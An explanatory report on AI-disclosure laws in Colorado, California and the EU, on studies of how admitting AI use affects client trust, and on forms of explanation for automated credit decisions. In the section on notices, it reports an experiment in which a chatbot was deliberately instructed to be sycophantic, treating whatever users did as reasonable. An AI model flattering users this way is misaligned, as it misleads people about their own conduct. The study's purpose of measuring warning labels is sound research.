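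Colorado's act applies when a business uses the technology to *materially influence* a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

California's rules apply only when the technology *substantially replaces* human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

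Both laws cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. Its act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas a business falls under California's rules only if it meets one of three tests:

- It has annual revenue of more than about $28 million.
- It processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.
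- It earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Colorado's act also covers data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). For example, California's privacy act exempts information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, including much of what a bank learns from a loan applicant.

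Insurance clients gain less from Colorado's act than its list of covered areas suggests. Insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms and outside data automatically count as complying in their insurance business. What their clients learn therefore depends on the notices the insurance commissioner requires. Most health-care providers and health plans must give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Both states' laws protect only individuals, so a company that a bank refuses gets no notice under either.

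In Colorado, a business must tell consumers clearly that it used or will use AI in a decision affecting them, and how they can find out more. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside an online application form, is enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the business has 30 days to describe in plain language what role AI played. The consumer can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The business may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the consumer that it is doing so.

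In California, a business must give people the notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must list the categories of personal information that affect the system's output, and describe the kind of output and how the business uses it. It must also state whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what part a human plays, and how the business would decide about someone who opted out. Finally, it must inform consumers of their rights to opt out and to get information, and that the business may not retaliate if they use those rights.

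| What the client learns | EU AI Act | Colorado | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | At the first exchange, unless obvious | At the exchange, under a separate chatbot act | Not required |
| Influence | From December 2027, for high-risk systems | Before the decision | When the business collects the data, or earlier |
| Role | No advance notice | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | In the advance notice |
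| System and data | No advance notice | On request, after an adverse outcome | Type of output and categories of data, in the advance notice |

The chatbot act in the table also starts on 1 January 2027. Operators of conversational AI services will have to tell users that they are interacting with AI, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

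California requires a much fuller notice, but from fewer businesses and for fewer decisions. A lender there can avoid the notice by giving a trained employee real authority over each application. That may well improve the decisions, but applicants would get no notice that a model had scored them.

### Four hard cases

The scope of Colorado's act may depend on rules from the state's Attorney General, who may clarify which uses of the technology it covers and must, by 1 January 2027, clarify the notices and rights that follow an adverse outcome. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "materially influence". The broader one covers any output whose impact is more than trifling, while the narrower one covers only an output that was a substantial factor in the decision. A revised draft of 6 October adopts the narrower definition,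 according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published final rules, so the details could still change.

Suppose a lender's clerk sees a model's score for every applicant and agrees with it 97 times out of 100. Both August versions presume material influence when the output is about the applicant, the clerk saw it before or while deciding, and the decision matches it. The presumption therefore covers 97 of the 100 decisions. But the lender has to give notice before the decision, when it can't know whether the clerk will agree with the score. In practice, it would have to notify all 100 applicants or be ready to rebut the presumption for nearly all of them.

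Under the narrower version, the lender could rebut it with evidence that the clerk understood the subject, had authority to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. This is close to California's test of human involvement. If the clerk reads the payslips, the lender might fall outside both laws, even if the clerk had already decided based on the score.

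Crenshaw objects to the presumption for the opposite reason, that a clerk and a model can reach the same conclusion on separate grounds. This is true, so a 97% agreement rate does not prove that the score influenced anyone. But a lender can test for influence fairly cheaply by hiding the score from clerks on a random sample of files until they have recorded a decision. If clerks agree with the hidden score 80% of the time and with the visible one 97% of the time, seeing the score changes at least 17 decisions in every 100. Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem because it covers systems that only assist with a decision.

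The EU's interaction notice does not apply to a chatbot that drafts replies for a person to send, because the AI reaches the client through a human intermediary. The Commission's list of conditions does not specify how carefully that person has to read the drafts. For published text on public matters, the Commission holds that checking the spelling is not human review, but it sets no such test for private replies. An employee who sends 200 drafts a day without reading them might therefore count as an intermediary, though the client is in effect talking to a machine.

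Colorado's act on automated decisions excludes tools that a person uses solely to draft text for human review of administrative processing. This exclusion probably covers a tool that drafts a reply about opening hours. It would be hard to argue that it covers a tool that drafts a proposal to refuse a loan, because that draft contains a recommendation.

Colorado also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise information for human review, unless the system produces an inference that materially influences the decision. The August draft counts any opinion or characterisation as an "other inference". Under that definition, a tool that reports "three employers in two years" is summarising, but it makes an inference if it calls this an "unstable work history".

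A summary can also change a decision by leaving something out. If the tool omits a letter in which the applicant explains a gap in employment, the clerk may refuse the loan even though the summary contains no inferences. It is unclear whether the draft rules would cover this. California's rules probably would not apply as long as the clerk really decides, but human involvement requires analysing "other relevant information", and a clerk who reads only the summary may not be doing so. The EU's Act exempts some preparatory tasks from its high-risk duties, but not if the system profiles people.

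A personalised price falls under Colorado's act only if it concerns one of the areas the act lists and is likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, or otherwise fundamentally alter that access. If similar borrowers pay 9% interest, a rate of 18% could probably meet that test, but a rate of 9.2% could not. Personalised air fares fall outside the act, however large the difference in price, because air travel is not on the list.

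California's rules concern the provision or denial of a service, so a lender that approved everyone but charged them different rates might owe no notice. EU consumer law already requires many online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making, whether or not this affects anyone's access. Sellers do not have to disclose whether personalisation raised or lowered the price.

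### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's legislature rewrote its AI law in 11 days. The bill reached the Senate on 1 May 2026 and passed on 12 May, with votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a court can block one and Congress can override it. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. Crenshaw and Zweifel-Keegan, writing later, both still give 1 January as the starting date. The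 law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes that date as conditional on the Attorney General finishing the rules, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

Supporters of the narrower law can point to clarity and cost. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as more operational than the 2024 law because it no longer treats every tool connected to AI as high-risk. The new law explicitly excludes calculators, spell-checkers and ordinary spreadsheets, among other tools, so a small landlord who keeps rents in a spreadsheet does not need a lawyer to check whether it is covered. Lower costs can also help clients, for instance if a small lender can then afford a model that approves good borrowers its old rules turned away.

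Business groups think even this version is too broad. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) warned that its wording could discourage innovation, and asked for a threshold closer to California's. Crenshaw objects that the October draft would make businesses name their sources of personal data, including the sources that supplied a data broker. That could be a lot of work for a lender with many suppliers. But the groups making these complaints represent the businesses that would have to pay, and Crenshaw also complains that the department has published no figures on compliance costs, so it is hard to judge how much money the narrower law saves.

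The main objection to the new law is that it dropped several requirements, which Davis Polk lists as mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a duty of reasonable care. Under those duties, a business would have had to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. A notice leaves clients to discover the discrimination themselves, which they usually can't do. Suppose a model refuses 30% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 15% from another. Every refused applicant could receive an accurate letter naming the model, its version and its data, but only someone who could compare all the decisions would see the pattern.

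Discrimination is still illegal, and the new act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable for it under the state's existing laws. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. But a refused applicant who sues needs evidence. The impact assessments that the 2024 law would have required might have provided it, but this is uncertain because the law never took effect and some businesses might have treated the assessments as paperwork.

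Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked the Attorney General for stronger rules. Enforcement may matter just as much, because consumers cannot sue over a missing notice and only the Attorney General can act. Until 2030, if the Attorney General thinks a violation can be corrected, the business usually gets 60 days to correct it before facing action. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

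## How telling clients about AI affects their trust

Most studies find that clients trust a business less when it tells them about its AI, but the size of the loss varies a great deal and some notices make no measurable difference. Researchers have been testing the effect of disclosure on trust since at least 2019, when Luo and colleagues ran an experiment on sales calls by chatbots.

Most of the research concerns work that people expect a human to do, such as designing a logo or writing a letter. The findings therefore apply better to a tax adviser's clients than to loan applicants, who may already assume that a computer is involved.

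### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged people, such as supervisors, professors, analysts and artists, or organisations, such as investment funds. In all 13 experiments, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed that they used AI for their work than in those who did not disclose this.

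*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the university, reports that more than 5,000 people took part in the research. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These figures appear to be falls in average ratings, not the percentage of clients who left.

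In the grading experiment, students trusted the professor less after the AI disclosure than when the professor had used a teaching assistant or disclosed nothing, according to Glessmer's (2025) blog post on the paper. So their lower trust was not just an objection to the professor delegating the grading.

Schilke and Reimann think the loss comes from reduced *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. Their paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) divides legitimacy into three judgements: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether they are being authentic. In one experiment, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the others saw only a loading icon. Those told about ChatGPT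 trusted the director about 15% less on average (2.38 compared with 2.81) and rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic.

Schilke and Reimann theorise that people first notice something unusual and only then start to doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. The results fit this order but can't establish it, as they acknowledge, because they measured the three judgements without manipulating them separately. Dismissing someone with a letter written by a chatbot may also seem callous in a way that using a chatbot to prepare a tax return does not.

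In the 2025 experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not participants already knew that AI was involved. It also fell when people softened the disclosure by saying, for instance, that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. A general dislike of algorithms cannot fully explain this, because participants trusted a person who used AI even less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone. Clients may question what a professional's fee covers if AI does the drafting.

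Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, perhaps after running the work through an AI detector. A business that does not disclose its AI use therefore risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing it.

Participants in these studies judged people they had just encountered. A client who has used the same accountant for ten years has much more evidence to judge by, and Schilke and Reimann leave open whether their results extend to such relationships. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what clients do with their money.

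### What happened when Kickstarter required disclosure

Kickstarter is a crowdfunding website where people pledge money to creative projects, usually in return for a product. Since 29 August 2023, it has required creators to disclose whether and how they use AI, and it displays their statements on the project's page. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) used this change to study how disclosure affects real spending across 35,832 projects that ended within a year before or after the rule began.

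Wang and Liang used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which measures how funding for AI projects changed after the rule and subtracts how funding for other projects changed over the same period. This accounts for changes across crowdfunding as a whole, such as a general fall in funding. Their estimates imply that AI projects raised about 25% more than otherwise similar projects before the rule and about 25% less after it. Relative to the other projects, their funding therefore fell by about 40% (0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6), and the exact estimate is 39.8%.

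The number of backers fell by 23.9%. Funds fell further, so the average pledge must also have fallen by about a fifth. An AI project's chance of reaching its funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

This method assumes that AI projects would have followed the same trend as other projects if Kickstarter had not introduced the rule. The two groups moved in parallel during the year before the rule, which supports the assumption. But something else could have affected AI projects after August 2023. For example, backers may have grown tired of AI products, or better tools may have attracted careless creators.

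The way Wang and Liang identified AI projects is a bigger problem. They counted a project as an AI project if its title or description contained one of 132 terms, such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT". About 15% of projects qualified. If these were spread evenly over the two years, around 3,060 ended after the rule began, but only 1,185 of those carried an AI disclosure. The 39.8% is therefore an estimate for projects that *mention* AI, most of which probably disclosed nothing under the rule.

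As a check, Wang and Liang matched projects that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule. The estimated losses were much larger, about 63% of funds and 47% of backers. However, the earlier projects may not have used AI, so these estimates could include any dislike backers have of AI-made products as well as the effect of disclosure.

Wang and Liang also studied how the wording of a disclosure mattered. They used a language model to score how specific and authentic each statement was, and a separate program to measure how upbeat it was. The table shows how much less likely projects with each kind of statement were to reach their funding goal than projects with no AI statement.

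| Feature of the disclosure | Loss without the feature | Loss with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Specific about how the creator used AI | 22.1 points | 14.0 points |
| Personal and honest in tone | 24.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Very upbeat | 16.2 points | 22.7 points |
| AI produced most of the main output | 17.4 points | 26.7 points |

Even projects with personal, honest-sounding statements did worse than projects with no statement, which fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that gentler wording doesn't remove the loss of trust.

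To find out why wording matters, Wang and Liang ran four small online experiments and analysed the answers of 266 people. Each participant read a project description with one of two versions of an AI statement, then rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. Specific statements scored 4.8 and vague ones 3.2, mainly because creators who could explain exactly how they used AI seemed more competent. Upbeat statements scored 3.2 and more restrained ones 4.6. The upbeat statements made participants suspect *AI washing*, meaning exaggerated or deceptive claims about AI, and this suspicion made the creator seem less competent. A personal tone had the opposite effect because it reduced the suspicion.

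Every participant in these four experiments saw some statement about AI, so the results help explain why some statements do better than others but don't show whether saying nothing would have done better still.

### Notices that change little

A notice is unlikely to affect trust if it tells people what they already know. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic by treating whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on their trust or on anything else the researchers measured, probably because most people talking to a chatbot already assume it is AI.

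Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships. Both lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But participants who saw them felt about as sure that they were in the right as those who saw no banner, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. A client whose adviser warns that AI may make mistakes could likewise become more wary of the adviser but follow the advice anyway.

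*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found high trust in advice that carried disclaimers, averaging 3.94 out of 5 across 378 responses. Participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw, but they rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5. People may therefore overestimate how much disclaimers affect them.

The amount of detail in a disclosure can matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), participants read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. All first read articles without any notice of AI use. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, and the other read articles with a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, confirmed that a human had checked the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

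The one-line notice made no clear difference to trust. The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale up to 15, but not in political articles. The share of participants willing to subscribe was 50% with no notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the detailed notice, although the last difference was only borderline significant overall. Yet 22 of the 34 participants whose answers counted said they preferred the detailed version. These results are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and the articles without a notice always came first.

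These findings seem to conflict with the Kickstarter results, where specific statements did better than vague ones. One possible reason is that the detailed news notices listed several jobs that AI had done, which gave readers more to worry about, while a specific Kickstarter statement could reassure backers that the creator knew what they were doing. Length may also matter, since some of Prajod and colleagues' participants compared the detailed notices to the cookie statements that people accept without reading.

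Research on advertising is also mixed. According to MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure*, Patil and Rice (2026) analysed eight studies, including data from Meta, and found that disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised machine efficiency. This fits the idea that people object to AI where they don't expect it. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) review other advertising research that found effects in both directions. Wang and Liang cite a study in which people continued to trust voice agents with cloned human voices more, even after learning that AI was involved.

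### Whether trust falls more for bad work

If disclosure helps clients judge a business's work, it should lower their trust in bad work more than in good work. Otherwise it makes clients more suspicious without helping them tell good work from bad. And if most of the work is good, the extra suspicion will mostly be of good work.

The evidence suggests that people often react more to an AI label than to the work. Prajod and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate. The effect was the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines a human had written. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from. It also cites Zhang and Gosline, who found that people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, but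 by a smaller margin once they knew which were which.

Reacting to the label can be reasonable. A client who can't assess a tax opinion has to use whatever clues are available. If opinions drafted with AI contain more mistakes on average, a client who learns that an adviser used AI has good reason to trust the opinion less, even if this particular one contains none. But if AI improves the average opinion, the same reaction makes the client's judgement worse. The client usually doesn't know which is true, and the answer may change as the systems improve.

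Disclosure is also a poor clue when only some businesses disclose. Suppose 100 accountants draft with AI. Fifty check every page and tell their clients they use AI, while the other fifty skim the drafts and don't tell their clients. Clients who treat disclosure as a warning will prefer the careless accountants. Schilke and Reimann have a similar concern about mandatory disclosure, and argue that authorities should enforce it strictly so that businesses that comply aren't put at a disadvantage.

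Better wording does not necessarily help clients judge quality either. In Wang and Liang's experiment on specific statements, participants rated the creator's competence at 5.8 out of 7 after reading the specific version and 3.8 after reading the vague one. Both versions were about the same project, and ChatGPT had produced one by rewriting the other. A business could therefore gain trust by hiring a better writer. On Kickstarter, specific statements may well come from more capable creators, in which case backers would be right to prefer them. But Wang and Liang tracked only how much money projects raised, so their study can't show whether these creators were more likely to deliver.

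### The argument for staying silent

Liz Lohn, who is in charge of product and AI at the *Financial Times*, told an audience of journalists that notices disclosing the use of AI were undermining the newspaper's brand, according to Tech Monitor. She said that readers who pay a high price associate such notices with cheapness, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions because they had the impression that too much of the content came from AI.

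Executives who hear such reports might reason as follows.

1. Telling clients about AI makes them trust the business less.
2. This loss of trust costs the business money.
3. A business may avoid a cost if doing so breaks no law and wrongs nobody.
4. Where the law does not require a notice, staying silent breaks no law and wrongs nobody, because the client gets the same work either way.
5. So businesses may stay silent wherever the law allows it.

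The argument matters most for work such as advice, reports and designs, which the notice laws mostly don't cover.

Premise 1 is true in many situations where clients expect human work. It is weaker for an airline's chatbot, because passengers can probably guess that they are talking to a machine. Evidence from Kickstarter and advertising supports Premise 2, but the premise doesn't account for clients finding out from somebody else. If they do, the business will probably lose more trust than it would have lost by disclosing.

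The experiments indicate that exposure reduces clients' trust more than disclosure does, but a firm that is very unlikely to be caught could still save money by keeping quiet about its use of AI. Suppose disclosure would cost a firm £10,000 in lost business and exposure would cost it £25,000. Silence is then cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40% (10,000 ÷ 25,000). The risk of exposure would give firms more reason to disclose if clients or regulators became better at detecting undisclosed AI use.

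Firms may also misjudge the risk, because they don't always know when their own employees have used AI.

Premise 4 has a deeper problem, even if nobody finds out. A business does not deserve a client's trust if the client would withdraw it on learning what the business concealed. If a company is paying for a particular person's judgement and its adviser passes off a chatbot's draft as that judgement, the company has not received what it agreed to buy, even if the adviser would have written the same words. The company also loses the chance to ask who checked the draft and whether its confidential data went into the chatbot.

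Someone who opposes disclosure could answer that businesses don't have to tell clients about every tool they use. Nobody expects an accountant to disclose a spreadsheet. The same person could add that disclosure may harm the clients it is meant to protect. If AI makes an audit more accurate, clients who leave because of a notice may end up with a worse auditor.

This answer is convincing for minor uses. Almost all of Prajod and colleagues' participants accepted AI for editing tasks such as rephrasing, and a few doubted that such uses need a notice. It is less convincing for work that the client is paying a person to do, because it lets each business decide that its own clients' objections are mistaken. A careless firm could use the same reasoning, probably just as sincerely. A firm with evidence that AI makes its audits more accurate can show clients that evidence along with the notice.

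The argument for not mentioning AI does not justify denying its use. A designer who never discusses software may accidentally leave the client with a false impression, but one who used AI and answers "I drew it all by hand" when the client asks is lying.

### Whether the loss of trust is shrinking

The argument would be much weaker if clients stopped minding the use of AI, which Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts could happen. If AI use becomes routine, people will no longer find it unusual, and they may not go on to question the commitment or sincerity of the person using it. But in an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether the trust penalty would fade.

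Comparisons between individuals only partly support this. Participants who viewed technology favourably or thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some. People who used AI often and knew it well also lost trust, so using AI oneself evidently doesn't remove the objection to other people using it.

Lucau and colleagues report that, in Danish surveys, private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, and professional use rose from 24% to 56%. An index of trust in AI from the same research centre was still at 0.41 in late 2025. However, the index measures trust in AI, not trust in people who admit using it, so trust in those people could have recovered without affecting the index.

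The trust penalty for disclosing AI use has not disappeared. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a 2022 finding that disclosure reduced trust in AI-written news. More recently, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 people, both for messages that AI had written entirely and for those it had only helped to write. These studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing their results can't show whether the effect has shrunk. Repeating one experiment every year with new participants would be a much better test.

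If the loss of trust does shrink, that may be because clients have stopped reading the notices rather than because they have come to accept AI. Six of the 40 people in Prajod and colleagues' study said they had missed or not read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. Businesses that don't disclose their AI use may also delay any real change in attitudes, because clients who seldom hear about it will go on thinking it is unusual.

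## What counts as an explanation of a decision

A client who learns that a model scored their application still doesn't know why the business turned them down. For that they need an explanation, meaning an account of why this decision came out as it did for them. People use the word for at least four different accounts, which answer different questions:

- *General description*: how does the system treat anybody's information?
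- *Factors*: which facts about this client counted?
- *Counterfactual*: what would have had to differ for the outcome to change?
- *Justification*: why is it right to decide on those facts, and to draw the line where the business drew it?

A client who asks one of these questions can easily get the answer to another. For example, someone who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know whether the refusal was fair, but receive a list of the data the bank looked at.

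### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who gets at least 40:

score = 20 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 8 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €2,800 a month and has missed two payments scores 20 + 28 − 16 = 32, so the lender refuses. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways.

| Form | What the lender could write |
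|---|---|
| General description | "We add points for income and subtract points for missed payments. You need 40 points." |
| Factors | "We refused your application because of your income and your two missed payments." |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved your application if you had missed one payment instead of two." |
| Justification | "Borrowers who score below 40 default so often that we would lose money by lending to them." |

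The general description applies to every applicant, so it explains this refusal only if the applicant can work out what it means for them. The version in the table omits the weights, so the applicant can't do this. If the lender published the whole formula, applicants could calculate their own scores and find the factors and counterfactuals themselves, but few real models are short enough for that.

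The list of factors is accurate but doesn't show which factor mattered more. To rank them, the lender has to compare the applicant with somebody, and the ranking can depend on whom it picks. Suppose the average applicant earns €3,500 and has missed one payment. Compared with that person, this applicant loses 7 points on income and 8 on missed payments, so missed payments come first. If the lender instead uses the average approved borrower, who earns €4,000 and has also missed one payment, the applicant loses 12 points on income and 8 on missed payments, so income becomes the main reason for the same refusal.

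The justification depends on facts about lending that the formula does not contain. If the lender earns €600 on a loan that is repaid and loses €5,400 on one that is not, it breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults (0.9 × 600 = 0.1 × 5,400). A cut-off of 40 makes business sense if about one in ten past borrowers with scores near 40 defaulted. The applicant might still object that the lender shouldn't count a payment missed during a hospital stay. That is an objection to the rule, and the other three forms of explanation give the applicant very little to support it.

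In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, Kerry Thornhill similarly distinguishes what led a system to produce its output from why the institution chose to act on it. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred from the result.

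### Choosing which counterfactual to report

The letter about missed payments is true, but the lender could also truthfully have written, "We would have approved your application if you had earned €3,600 a month." With that income, the applicant would have scored 20 + 36 − 16 = 40. The lender approves anyone whose monthly income is at least €2,000 plus €800 for each missed payment, so it could also truthfully say that an applicant with no missed payments would need only €2,000.

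The choice of reason affects what the applicant does next. If one of the two missed payments is a clerical error, the letter about missed payments would probably lead the applicant to check their credit file and find the mistake, while the letter about income would lead them to seek a pay rise. If the payment record is correct but the lender has overlooked €800 of regular overtime, the letter about income is the useful one. A lender that wanted to avoid disputes could cite whichever fact it was surest of without stating anything false, and the applicant could not tell that something had been left out.

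A rule requiring the counterfactual with the smallest change would be hard to apply, because there is no natural way to say whether one missed payment is a smaller change than €800 a month. It is also not obvious which change is easier to make. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, though it may eventually drop off their file, and a rise of €800 would be an increase of 29%.

In this example the lender could report both changes. With hundreds of inputs, it would have to select which changes to report. A fixed rule, such as always covering the data that the client is best placed to check, would at least prevent the lender from choosing to suit itself in each case. Even a well-chosen counterfactual describes a past decision, so it doesn't guarantee approval for an applicant who comes back next year with €3,600. The lender may have changed its formula by then.

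### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's main case on explanations began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, as the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

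The company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this didn't allow her to understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final. The company gave CK no further information, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the next court noticed that the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, even though the information the company had given her showed that her credit standing was very good.

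That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores that the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

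In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. For CK, this meant that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the one it actually used.

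The company could not meet this duty by handing over an algorithm. The judges reasoned that the right exists so people can give their point of view and contest the decision, which requires a concise and intelligible explanation. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet that standard. A business must explain even a complex system. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual, telling CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

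A formula can still sometimes be a good explanation. The lender in the example could send its formula, with the cut-off and the applicant's two figures, and most applicants could probably follow it.

The judgment leaves some doubt about how much detail clients can expect. One passage requires enough information for the person to understand *which* of their data the business used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the client must also be able to understand *how* the business used them. A bare list of factors might meet the first standard but not the second. The press release isn't binding, but the fuller standard fits better with the right to an explanation of the procedure.

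A more serious problem is that clients may understand a simple explanation but be unable to check it because it leaves out too much. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but CK had reason to doubt it only because she was refused despite a very good score. A customer with a middling score would have had no such clue. The expert's list would have let CK test the company's account, but the judges did not adopt it as a general minimum.

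The Court of Justice held that if a business thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the client may see. It must do this case by case, so the judges ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Protecting secrets can limit what the client learns, but should not be a reason to withhold all information.

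The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a first step. Credit agencies have long refused to disclose how much weight they give to different data, and consumers still can't demand the weights directly. They depend on an authority to review the weights and decide whether to pass them on. The process can also be slow. More than five years after CK won a final ruling, the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

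### Duties to explain in other laws

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. The EU AI Act's Article 86 would reach further, covering decisions that a business takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, including those an employee takes after looking at a score. People can obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

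It is doubtful that clients can use Article 86 before December 2027. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026, and it is outside Chapter III, which contains most of the Act's postponed duties, so it may already be in force. But it gives rights only against users of *high-risk* systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in Chapter III. If the postponement covers Article 6, as it appears to, no listed system is legally high-risk yet, and the right does not yet apply to any of them. A client could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list, which already exists. A court might accept that argument, but a borrower who has been refused a loan would be unwise to rely on it.

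Borrowers may get more help from the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic. The word "involves" suggests that the right applies even if an employee makes the final decision.

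Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, applicants are entitled to the specific principal reasons for an *adverse action* such as a refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it can name a factor such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The law covers companies that apply for credit as well as consumers, so it protects some business clients whom the Colorado and California laws leave out.

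A list of factors can hide large differences between applicants. Suppose a second applicant to the lender in the example earns €1,500 a month and has missed five payments, for a score of 20 + 15 − 40 = −5. The lender could give both applicants the same two reasons, income and missed payments. But the first would have got a loan with one fewer missed payment, while the second would have scored only 35 even with no missed payments.

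The act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it, within 30 days of an adverse outcome. This requirement doesn't mention the reasons for the decision. A business could arguably comply by writing "We refused your application, and an automated score was one of the things we considered."

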